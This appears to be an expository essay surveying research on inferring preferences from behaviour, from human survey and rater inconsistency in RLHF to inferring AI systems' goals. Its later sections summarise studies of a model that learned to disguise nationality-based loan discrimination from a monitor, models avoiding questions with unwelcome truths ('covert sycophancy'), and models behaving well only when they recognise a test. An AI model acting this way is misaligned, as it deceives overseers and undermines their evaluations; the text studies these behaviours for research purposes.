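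Suppose three people in ten have a fixed opinion and the other seven toss a coin each time they are asked. Half of the coin-tossers will repeat their answer by chance, so 65 per cent of people will take the same side twice, which matches Converse's figure of thirteen in twenty. Fewer than half of those people have an opinion, so someone can give the same answer twice without having a view on the matter.

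Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people with real opinions would also give unstable answers if the questions were vague. John Zaller proposed in 1992 that people hold many conflicting considerations about an issue and answer based on whichever ones come to mind. If Achen or Zaller is right, an observer can learn something about what a person thinks by averaging her answers, which would not be possible if she answered at random.

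### Preferences that depend on the question

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed 173 students pairs of bets, each made up of a safer bet and a riskier one with a bigger prize. The students chose one bet from each pair, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. In one pair from their experiments, the safer bet had a 35 in 36 chance of winning $4 and otherwise lost $1. The riskier bet had an 11 in 36 chance of winning $16 and otherwise lost $1.50. Both bets were worth about $3.85 on average.

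Many students chose the safer bet but asked for more money to give up the riskier one. For 127 of the 173, this happened with every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. An observer would infer from their choices that they preferred the safer bet, but from their prices that they preferred the riskier one. Noisy rationality doesn't explain this well, because random slips should also produce plenty of reversals in the other direction, and these were much rarer. A more likely explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that poor experiments had produced the effect, but in 1979 they found it in their own experiments too, including when people played for real money.

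Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct their preferences when they need them, using whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. His claim is most plausible when the options are close or unfamiliar. Almost everyone would choose $16 in cash over $4, however the experimenter worded the offer.

People can also fail to notice when they are given something they didn't choose. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Participants detected at most 26 per cent of the swaps, including those they mentioned only afterwards. Some justified their choice with details that appeared only in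 the wrong photograph. One person mentioned liking earrings, although the woman they had chosen wore none.

This effect, called choice blindness, makes people's explanations poor evidence of why they chose something, but it doesn't show that they chose at random. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes a similar experiment in which fifty people compared pairs of AI responses and then explained their choices, with 200 swaps in all. Some people who reported no swap gave reasons that fitted the response they had originally picked. They evidently remembered something about why they had liked it, although they didn't realise they were looking at a different one.

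### How language models learn from comparisons

Developers of language models rely on judgements like these in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A program called a reward model learns to give each response a score that predicts the raters' choices, and the developers then train the language model to write responses with high scores. The usual formula for the probability that a rater picks response A over response B is

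P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

where r is the score. This is noisy rationality with two options and β set to 1.

Suppose raters pick A 60 per cent of the time. The formula then puts A's score about 0.4 above B's. Every rater might slightly prefer A, or a fifth of them might firmly prefer A while the rest toss a coin. The reward model gives A the same score in both cases, and collecting one judgement from each of a million more raters wouldn't show which is true.

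### Four kinds of rating

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether ratings express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They distinguish four kinds of rating, using examples from PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries talked to language models and rated the replies. In each example, one person gave different scores to identical replies.

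| Kind of rating | Why the rater gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The task demands a score, but the rater has no preference | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for a polite reply to "Hello" |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view from whatever stands out at the time | Scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misreads the reply or misunderstands the task | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt |
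| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, which may still be forming | Scores of 63 and 85 for agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person |

To tell these apart, Ghafouri and colleagues propose four consistency tests. Raters can score the same item on different days, score two wordings of the same request, see two responses in both orders, or score several items about the same value. An unstable score for identical content suggests a non-attitude, especially if the content is trivial. A score that changes with the wording suggests a constructed preference.

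A rater who passes every test may still mean something different from the developers by a word such as "helpful". One rater can consistently take it to mean informative while another consistently takes it to mean comforting. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found this problem in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* when they analysed 1,500 PRISM participants' descriptions of how an AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49 per cent of participants, but some of them wanted sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views.

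In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which someone gave identical replies scores that differed by at least 15 points out of 100. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine preference. These counts cover only the inconsistent cases, so they don't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes. The classification also depended on the researchers' judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

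Differences in the accompanying replies may also explain why the greeting received 10, 50 and 100. PRISM participants usually scored several models' replies to the same message together, so a plain greeting could receive 100 beside three bad replies and 10 beside three charming ones. The rater would then resemble Sen's guest, whose decision whether to take an apple depended on what else was in the bowl.

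The researchers studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people scored how harmful requests to an AI would be. Three pairs of requests seemed to ask for the same thing in different words, and raters scored the two versions more than 30 points apart 16.7 per cent of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown. It is hard to think of a value that would justify this difference, although only one researcher judged which requests were equivalent.

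### What happens without the inconsistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues report that leaving out the most inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests. In simulated panels of five raters, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. Small panels are common, so a developer's choice of raters could easily change what a model learns to refuse.

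The more consistent half also gave harm scores 13.19 points higher on average. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the paper's abstract presents it as the amount by which filtering moves the mean rating. If both halves contributed the same number of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the mean by about 6.6 points.

These results depend on a different measure of consistency from the repeated greetings. For each rater, the researchers compared how much her scores varied among requests on one theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied among random sets of requests. If the two were about equal, the researchers treated her as inconsistent. But requests on the same theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. A rater who thinks carefully about each one may vary her scores within every theme, while another who condemns anything that mentions self-harm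 will look very consistent. Filtering by this measure might remove some of the more careful raters along with the careless ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say nobody has yet shown whether such filtering produces better reward models.

They also consider the objection that the raters were not paying attention. They reply that inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks, and that neither demographic nor psychological characteristics predicted who would be inconsistent. If so, developers can't solve the problem by selecting different raters. The researchers recommend that developers repeat 5 to 8 per cent of the items and let raters say that they are unsure.

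### What people say they want and what they reward

Before talking to any model, the PRISM participants also said how important they considered qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety. The working paper *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared these stated preferences with the scores that 1,396 participants gave to 29,347 responses from 21 models. Among responses to the same prompt, participants gave longer ones higher scores. One standard deviation of extra length went with 5.56 more points out of 100, more than for any other feature measured, although the survey hadn't asked about length.

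To compare priorities with ratings, Chen and colleagues first measured each quality from the text, using varied vocabulary as a sign of creativity, for example, and the number of warnings as a sign of safety. People who cared more about a quality hardly favoured responses that scored higher on its text measure. The average effect was 0.09 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Readers could easily take this to mean that people don't know what they want, or don't reward it when they get it.

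But the result changed when the researchers measured the same qualities through other participants' impressions of each model. People who said they valued creativity did tend to give higher scores to models that others found creative. The average effect across the seven qualities was now 0.93 points. It disappeared when the researchers paired each priority with the wrong quality, so it didn't come only from people preferring models that were better overall. Varied vocabulary is evidently a poor measure of what people mean by creativity. So the size of the gap between stated and revealed preferences depended on how the researchers described the responses, much as the guest's consistency depended on how Sen described the apples.

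More specific statements were better evidence of specific tastes. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. Their priorities among the seven abstract qualities didn't predict how much weight they gave length.

The study also shows that stable preferences can produce unstable measurements. Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between people, especially in how much they liked long answers. Yet when they split each person's conversations in two and estimated her tastes from each half, the estimates were almost unrelated, with an average correlation of 0.02. They then simulated people whose stable tastes differed as much as the participants' seemed to, and again got correlations close to zero. The participants had a median of six conversations each, which was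 too few to measure anyone's tastes well. This supports Achen's objection to Converse, that people can have real views and still look inconsistent.

It also limits what a developer can do with the information. In 65.8 per cent of cases, a model that ignored individual differences correctly predicted which of two responses a participant would score higher. Adding stated priorities didn't detectably improve accuracy, and the most useful personal information raised it by only 0.13 percentage points, compared with 1.11 points from using a better general model.

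The answers people like to read also differ from the answers they write. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, trained language models on answers that people had posted online, giving more weight to those that other people had voted for. The models became better at predicting which answers people prefer and worse at predicting the answers people write. Shuffling the weights at random worsened predictions of what people write at least as much, so the loss comes from weighting some answers above others, regardless of which ones people like. Still, someone who says that a model should "learn from human behaviour" has to decide whether that means what people write or what they choose.

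### Clicks and second thoughts

Companies often use engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent reading, to infer what people want. Smitha Milli and colleagues tested this inference in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). In February 2023 they had about 800 Twitter users judge tweets that the site's engagement-based algorithm had picked for them, along with the latest tweets from people they followed.

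Among political tweets, 62 per cent of the algorithm's picks expressed anger, compared with 52 per cent of the latest tweets, and 46 per cent attacked the other political side, compared with 38 per cent. Users said the algorithm's political picks made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer these picks to the latest tweets. They did slightly prefer the algorithm's picks when all subjects were included, so engagement is some evidence of what users value, though it seems to be least reliable for the content that provokes people most.

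Milli and colleagues also worked out what would happen if the site ranked tweets by what users said they wanted to see. Users would see less anger and hostility, but possibly also fewer views from the other side. Someone who values hearing from opponents might not accept these stated preferences as conclusive either.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues argue in *The Inversion Problem* (2024) that designers often have a program predict one thing while hoping it will find another. A recommendation system predicts clicks to find what people like, but people can click mindlessly. A program that learns from radiologists predicts the diagnoses they made, including those they made when tired, while its designers want the diagnoses the radiologists would make on reflection. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that such systems should use psychology to infer the mental state behind the behaviour.

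This is good advice if the designers know enough psychology. But it commits them to a model of how people choose, with the problems of separating goals from mistakes. A company can check within seconds whether it predicted a click correctly, while its logs don't record whether the click was mindless. Designers may therefore prefer predicting clicks even if they accept the argument.

### Relying on choices

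An economist could accept all this evidence and still argue that choices are the best evidence we have of what people value. Saying that you value thoughtful journalism takes no effort, while reading a long article takes an hour. People describing their preferences may also want to impress the interviewer, or may be as wrong about their reasons as the people in Johansson's experiment.

But choices can conflict too. In 2009, B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a cautious rule that ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, however the options are presented. Suppose a woman in a cafeteria takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front of the counter. The rule doesn't rank cake against fruit, but it can still rank both above the boiled cabbage she never takes.

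This avoids attributing to her a preference she may not have, but it does little to help the cafeteria manager, who has to put something at the front. The more a person's choices depend on presentation, the fewer of her options the rule can rank. Presentation seems to matter most on unfamiliar and contested questions, which are the kind AI developers ask raters about.

### The inner rational agent

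Other economists think the woman does have a preference between cake and fruit, and that her errors hide it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of nudging people towards better choices, appeal to what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An observer who follows this approach removes the effects of ignorance, confusion and temptation from the woman's behaviour and treats what remains as her true preference.

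Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016) that this pictures a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists who use this picture assume that the inner agent has consistent preferences, but don't offer a psychological theory to explain where they come from. Infante and colleagues imagine someone with ordinary human feelings who knows everything relevant and never makes a mistake in reasoning. Cake at the front of the counter may still look more tempting to this person than cake at the back. Knowledge and logic don't determine how tempting a cake ought to be, so removing errors might leave a preference that still depends on where the cake is placed.

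Their objection is convincing about the cafeteria, where it is hard to say what mistake the woman has made. It is weaker when someone is definitely wrong about the facts, as with Romeo and the poison, or the rater who approves code because she misses its security flaw. An observer can often correct a false belief without assuming that the person has a complete set of consistent preferences underneath. The purification approach goes wrong when it treats every inconsistency as a factual mistake.

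Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, suggest a less strict standard, resource rationality, which treats many apparent errors as sensible uses of limited time and thought. Someone who shops from habit may be saving herself the effort of comparing forty kinds of tea. An observer using this standard would give more weight to decisions that people had thought about for longer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues hope that it can also help with Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since a woman who always picks what she hates would be making poor use of any amount of thought. That seems right, but assuming that people use their minds sensibly is another normative assumption. If Infante and colleagues are right, even unlimited thought might not settle whether someone prefers the cake.

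### Reasons and norms

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more broadly that preferences shouldn't be treated as basic. A preference ranks one option above another but doesn't include the reasons, and without those we can't tell how someone will judge an option she hasn't met before. They propose that people first evaluate options by separate standards such as beauty, honesty or health, then weigh the results against each other where they can, and only then decide.

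Sometimes people can't weigh competing values against each other. One example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. A woman facing this choice may be unable to say which is better. A little extra money on one side wouldn't settle it, as it would if she were indifferent. If she emigrates, an observer using a single reward function will infer that she values security more than freedom, but she may have picked one only because she had to.

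The three-stage account is more realistic than a reward function, but harder to infer from behaviour. The same decision could result from different standards, different ways of weighing them, or different rules for resolving conflicts between them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little, and suggest also using what language models have learned from text about how people use words like "helpful" and "honest".

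They also propose that AI systems follow norms suited to their role, such as the standards of a good assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy a user's preferences. The people affected would negotiate and agree on these norms. This proposal is unusual. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and used preferences in their place.

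Norms could make a user's unstable preferences less of a problem. We expect a good doctor to warn patients about a dangerous drug whether they ask for it calmly or angrily, and we could expect the same of an assistant. But someone has to find out which norms people accept, probably by asking them. The people who scored the reactor requests were judging whether an AI would do harm by answering, which is close to applying a norm, and some of their scores still changed with the wording.

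### Inferring values from other values

In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about finding order in what people want. He starts from the idea that we care about many things we never get the chance to show. For example, he doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom, but he has never had to run away from one, so no record of his behaviour could show this directly. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, doesn't want one either, because a scorpion would threaten other things the cousin presumably values, such as his health.

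De Font-Reaulx proposes that machines should reason in the same way. In his formula, the value V of an outcome o is its value in itself, r(o), plus the difference it makes to the person's chances of other outcomes she cares about:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The sum runs over those other outcomes x. Suppose Miriam values having flu at −10 and not having it at 0, and believes that vaccination would reduce her risk from 20 to 8 per cent. The impact of vaccination is then −0.8 − (−2) = 1.2. If she values getting a sore arm at −0.2, vaccination is worth 1 to her overall.

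A machine that sees Miriam getting vaccinated might infer that she finds it rewarding in itself, and keep booking her appointments. If it uses de Font-Reaulx's formula, it can predict that she wouldn't get vaccinated if she were already immune, because the vaccine would have no impact and would still give her a sore arm. It can also infer that she would welcome another way of avoiding flu.

This is a sensible way to extend what we know about someone, and it could reduce the amount of behaviour a machine needs to observe. It works best where people's basic values are obvious, as they are when people encounter scorpions. Knowing that the emigrant values both freedom and security doesn't tell us how she will choose between them. Inferring someone's values from an action is even less certain. Miriam may not mind flu at all, and may have got vaccinated to protect her grandmother or satisfy her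 employer.

Constructed preferences also don't always come from sound reasoning about more basic values. The students who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other presumably wanted money throughout. That basic value was easy to guess, but which bet they preferred depended on how Lichtenstein and Slovic asked.

De Font-Reaulx leaves open what a machine should do when a value depends on a false belief. His example is a man who values smoking only because he wrongly thinks it barely affects his health. The formula gives smoking a positive value if it uses the man's own beliefs, but may give it a negative value if it uses accurate ones. Identifying why he smokes therefore doesn't settle whether the machine should give him a cigarette.

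## Inferring the goals of AI systems from what they do

De Font-Reaulx could be confident that Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in his bedroom because he knows what people are like. We rely on similar knowledge with animals. A dog has a body much like ours and gets hungry, tired and frightened, so when it scratches at the door we start with a short list of things it might want. A language model, a program trained to continue text, has no body to keep alive, and nobody has a list of its drives, if it has any. Because it has learned from human writing, it can write what a thirsty person would write without having anything like thirst. Its resemblance to a person in writing is therefore poor evidence that we should interpret it as we would a person, though it makes doing so tempting.

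### Reflexes, plans and parts

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, discuss methods for detecting when an AI system is trying to mislead people. Testing such a method requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have enough of these examples, because the label depends on what the system believes and wants. They think a system's beliefs and wants are difficult to establish at best, and that for current language models there may be no single right answer about what they are.

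A comparison with animals shows what can be missing when we infer an AI system's goals from what it does. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then goes out and plays. It may be trying to give its owner a false belief, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. We can test this by seeing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. If it keeps whining, that suggests a habit.

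Smith and colleagues ask the same question about a model that Farquhar and colleagues trained in 2025. One copy of the model summarised loan applications, and another read the summaries and decided on the loans. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically. If a bank clerk did this, we would suspect a plan to hide discrimination. Smith and colleagues think a reflex is more likely in a model with such narrow training, though they say somebody would have to investigate to find out.

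Role-play also makes it harder to infer a model's goals from its behaviour. Researchers often get models to deceive by putting them in a fictional scenario, and it is then unclear whether the model is trying to mislead anybody or following an instruction to play a part. We can see how an actor who plays a poisoner behaves after he leaves the theatre, but a language model's usual character, the helpful assistant, is itself a product of training, so it isn't obvious what would count as the model being out of character. A prompt can also change what a model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts its earlier answers may still be honest.

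Researchers have an advantage over the dog's owner because they can run a model many times on slightly different prompts, changing what it has reason to believe and checking whether its actions change to match. Smith and colleagues recommend this, but interpreting the results still requires a theory of how prompts affect the model's beliefs.

### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought we can often treat something as having beliefs and goals without knowing how it works inside, an approach he called the intentional stance. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, illustrate it with a bear that hibernates as if it believed cold weather makes food scarce. This description helps us anticipate what bears might do as the climate changes, whatever is happening in their brains.

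A behaviourist about AI holds that only prediction matters. If someone asks whether a model cares about people or only imitates caring, the behaviourist asks how a model that cares would act differently from one that imitates, and sees nothing left to argue about if it wouldn't. This view would save us from some fruitless disputes, and it resembles Gul and Pesendorfer's case for mindless economics.

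However, the behaviourist needs to predict what a system will do in situations nobody has observed, and two goals that fit the same record of behaviour can lead to different actions in a new environment. Deception makes prediction harder, since a deceptive system would behave well until the situation changed in its favour. Bellot and colleagues have worked out how much we can infer from a record of behaviour for one kind of agent.

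### Two world models for one clinic

Bellot and colleagues assume that an AI system acts as if it had a world model, a set of causal relationships from which it predicts the results of its decisions. To make the observer's task easier, they also assume that the AI always takes the decision with the highest expected utility, and that the observer knows what that utility is and can see how much each decision produces. The AI is also "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision are correct in the environment where the observer watches it. The observer doesn't know what the AI expects to happen in other environments.

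In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, numbered 0 and 1, and wants as many patients as possible to recover. There are five equally common types of patient, which nobody can tell apart directly. Each type normally has one of two levels of blood pressure. A separate drug then becomes available that sets the blood pressure of anyone who takes it to level 1, and we want to know which treatment the AI will choose for those patients. The last two columns below show what works at level 1 under two world models the AI might have.

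| Patient type | Normal blood pressure | What works normally | With the drug, first world model | With the drug, second world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Level 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 1 |
| 2 | Level 0 | Treatment 1 | Neither | Treatment 0 |
| 3 | Level 0 | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |
| 4 | Level 1 | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Level 0 | Neither | Treatment 1 | Treatment 0 |

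Without the drug, treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent. Both world models reproduce these figures, along with every other pattern in the clinic's records. With the drug, the first world model predicts that treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent, so the AI would choose treatment 1. The second predicts 40 per cent for treatment 1 and 80 per cent for treatment 0, so the AI would choose treatment 0. An observer who knows the AI's goal exactly therefore still can't predict which treatment it would choose with the drug.

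The two models disagree only about patients of types 2, 3 and 5, whom nobody has ever seen with blood pressure at level 1. This also shows what the records can rule out. Types 1 and 4 make up 40 per cent of patients, and among them the results are known. They contribute 0.4 to the success rate of treatment 1 and 0.2 to that of treatment 0. The remaining 60 per cent could add anything from 0 to 0.6 to either rate. Treatment 1's advantage, as the AI sees it, must therefore lie between

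(0.4 + 0) − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4 and (0.4 + 0.6) − (0.2 + 0) = 0.8

Without any records, it could have been anywhere from −1 to 1. The records rule out some extreme beliefs, but they don't rule out either treatment.

The records would rule out a treatment if fewer patients were unfamiliar. Suppose 90 per cent of patients normally had level 1, and those of them who recovered made up 70 per cent of all patients with treatment 1 and 30 per cent with treatment 0. The other 10 per cent couldn't close that 40-percentage-point gap, so the AI would certainly not choose treatment 0. Bellot and colleagues prove that whenever their condition for ruling out a decision fails, some world model that fits the records would lead the AI to take that decision.

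### Relaxing the assumptions

Observing the AI in more environments narrows the range. Bellot and colleagues prove that the records rule out nothing if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, not how. They also consider an AI whose beliefs about the clinic are slightly wrong. In one calculation, allowing errors of up to 0.1 in the AI's probabilities widens the range from [−0.4, 0.8] to [−0.55, 0.88].

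For anyone trying to infer goals, the most important assumption is that the observer already knows the goal, and Bellot and colleagues relax this too. The AI may have learned to pursue some internal measure of health that usually goes with recovery, instead of recovery itself. If the AI counts at least 90 per cent of recoveries as successes, treatment 1's advantage lies between −0.64 and 0.82. If we assume nothing about how the measure relates to recovery, the range returns to −1 to 1, and the clinic's records don't help us predict what the AI will do with the new drug.

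This is a worst case, because it allows every world model that fits the records, however odd. The AI's designers may know something about how it was trained that makes the second world model unlikely, but they could not learn this by watching the AI in the clinic, however long they watched.

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an observer can tell if an AI believes its decisions are fair. They count a decision as fair to someone if, according to the AI's world model, the expected result would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Suppose 60 per cent of the women recover with a treatment. The AI may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered had they been men, so the difference in recovery rate could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the women's recovery rate, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore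 never show from behaviour alone that the AI believes it is being unfair, or that it believes it is nearly fair.

We can learn a little more about harm from behaviour. Here, a treatment harms a patient if another treatment would have left the patient better off. If treatment 1 works for 60 per cent of patients and treatment 0 for 40 per cent, these rates alone allow the AI to believe that treatment 1 harms anywhere from 0 to 40 per cent of patients. The paper's general formula gives the same range for these numbers but doesn't fit the paper's definition of harm. If both treatments always worked, the formula would put the harm at 100 per cent, although no patient could have done better.

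### Twenty models choose their work

Researchers can offer a model choices instead of waiting to see what it does. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 language models from ten developers pairs of tasks and required them to start on whichever they chose, so that each choice had a consequence. Economists do much the same when they pay people according to their choices, so that careless answers cost them money. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a stable disposition to choose one thing over another, and take no position on whether models experience anything.

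In the first experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 temperatures to Celsius or converting 40. Three kinds of task were tedious and three were creative, such as inventing joke meanings for acronyms. Among tasks that needed similar amounts of text, most models chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious than when it was creative. This difference tended to be larger in more capable models. Its correlation with capability was 0.83 among the nine models that always reason before answering and 0.58 among the nine that never do, though the second correlation could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

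In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from the website Quora. For the other 20, the researchers told the models to write essays about anything they liked, then had a language model invent a question that each essay might answer. Nearly every model favoured these "leisure" questions over every other kind. In the third experiment, which used professional tasks, the models tended to choose scientific and technical work and avoid real estate.

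Wang and colleagues describe the models as tedium-averse and leisure-seeking. These descriptions come from human life, and other explanations fit the same choices. A long list of temperatures offers many chances to make a definite mistake, while a joke acronym can't be marked wrong, so a model that tends to avoid errors might look as if it found the work tedious. People wrote the Quora questions and a language model wrote the leisure questions, so the models may have been responding to the difference in style. The leisure questions also led to the kind of answer the models most readily produce when left alone, and separating enjoyment from ease would take another experiment.

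The models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. With other features of the questions held constant, a high chance of an unwelcome truth lowered a question's Elo rating, a measure borrowed from chess, by 310 points. This means a model would pick it over a similar question without that drawback only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this covert sycophancy, because the model avoids upsetting people by not answering at all. But a model might also make these choices because it was trying to be kind or had learned that such conversations go badly.

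### First or second

Many models strongly favoured an option because of where it appeared. Between equally attractive professional tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the one listed first by odds of 257 to 1, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured the one listed second by about 40 to 1. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and estimated the effect of position separately, so their average results should still hold. But Llama behaves much like the woman in the cafeteria who takes whichever of cake or fruit is at the front, so anyone who saw it make a single choice would learn almost nothing about which task it preferred.

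Position bias also affects the evidence for the claim that more capable models have more coherent preferences. The researchers counted cycles, in which a model chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles, with a correlation of −0.67, which weakened only to −0.60 when the researchers excluded models with strong position biases. On professional tasks, the same exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could well be chance (p = 0.42). Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all the models, since a model that chooses by position is incoherent whatever the reason. That makes sense for predicting choices, but those results are weaker evidence that capable models have more coherent goals, because on professional tasks these models may mostly have been better at ignoring the order of the options.

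### When models may decline to choose

All three of these experiments forced a choice. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when models can answer that they have no preference or that it depends. They showed 24 language models pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, asked which value in each pair mattered more, and ranked the values by the answers. They then ranked the values again using 3,000 dilemmas in which the values conflicted. They call the first ranking stated and the second revealed, although the models only said what they would do in the dilemmas. Wang and colleagues would presumably count both as stated, since they criticise an earlier study for treating hypothetical cases as revealed preferences.

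The agreement between the two rankings, measured on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, depended heavily on which answers were allowed:

| Questions about values | Dilemmas | Agreement between the rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Must choose | Must choose | Varied widely, about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| May decline | Must choose | Generally much higher, about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
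| May decline | May decline | Near zero or negative for many models |

The first change probably helped because it removed answers that were little better than guesses. The second had the opposite effect because many models then declined to choose in most of the dilemmas, so the researchers had to rank 16 values from a few decisive answers. There is therefore no single gap between what these models say and what they choose. Declining may also be the best answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy in general, but a ranking cannot record that answer.

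Mahajan and colleagues also gave each model its own stated ranking as an instruction before showing it the dilemmas. This didn't reliably bring the model's choices closer to the ranking, and for Claude models it made the agreement worse. If the stated ranking described goals the models were already trying to follow, we would expect a reminder not to reduce the agreement.

Answers can be inconsistent even when they are all numbers. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge what a user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms, based on the user's description of what they wanted. Some questions asked for the most the user would pay for an item. Others gave two items with prices and asked how much the second price would have to change for the user to be indifferent between them.

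Suppose two flights each cost $250, and a model answers that the user would pay up to $300 for the first and $380 for the second. The second flight's price should then be able to rise by $80 before the user stops preferring it. If the model answers $30 when asked directly how much the price could rise, no single set of dollar values fits all its answers. Ford and colleagues repeated each question and compared the average answers, so random variation can't explain persistent differences. They found large ones, especially between the two kinds of question.

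The test assumes that an offer is worth the item's value minus its price, which may not be true for someone on a tight budget. It also concerns a model's judgements about somebody else, so it isn't direct evidence about the model's own goals. But it is a useful warning for anyone who fits a reward function to a model's answers, because the fitting procedure will always return the best available function, even if none fits well. Lichtenstein and Slovic's students were similarly inconsistent about bets, so the problem isn't peculiar to machines.

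### A key that opens nothing

Researchers can also look inside a model while it pursues a goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text maps of grids and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. A smaller share of its moves were optimal on larger and more obstructed grids. Someone who scored only its moves might conclude that it pursued the goal less on hard grids, when it may have been worse at finding the way. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no detectable difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

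Some grids contained a key that opened a door on the way to the goal, and the model handled these perfectly. When the researchers removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards it. Other grids had two equally short routes to the goal, one of which passed through a useless key, and the model picked up the key 67.3 per cent of the time. An observer who assumed noisy rationality with β = 1 would infer that the key was worth about 0.7 units of reward to the model. That could be true in some sense, but the instructions had explained what keys and doors were for, so the model may have taken the key to be part of the task.

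Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that predict facts about a situation from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map, so some of its wrong turns may have been sensible given a mistaken map, just as Harold's walk to a locked library was sensible if he thought it was open.

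This improves on watching the moves alone, because it gives the observer evidence about beliefs that doesn't come from the actions those beliefs are meant to explain. But the researchers used the probes to find where the goal was, and they already knew what the goal was because they had put it in the prompt. A goal that nobody had written down would be harder to look for. A probe can also recover information that the model doesn't use.

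### Models that recognise a test

All these experiments were tests, and Wang and colleagues note that recent models are often aware when they are being tested. A person who drives slowly during a driving test may speed the rest of the time. If a model likewise acts differently when it recognises a test, its test results show only part of its policy, and its behaviour in real use remains unobserved.

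Suppose an observer initially thinks it equally likely that a model always behaves well or that it behaves well only when it recognises a test. If the second kind of model recognises 90 per cent of tests, independently each time, it will pass 20 tests in a row with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. After 20 passes, the odds are about 8 to 1 that the model always behaves well. If the second kind recognises 99 per cent of tests, the same 20 passes give odds of only about 1.2 to 1. Both calculations assume independence, but a model that recognises one test will probably recognise another written in the same style, in which case further passes add little evidence.

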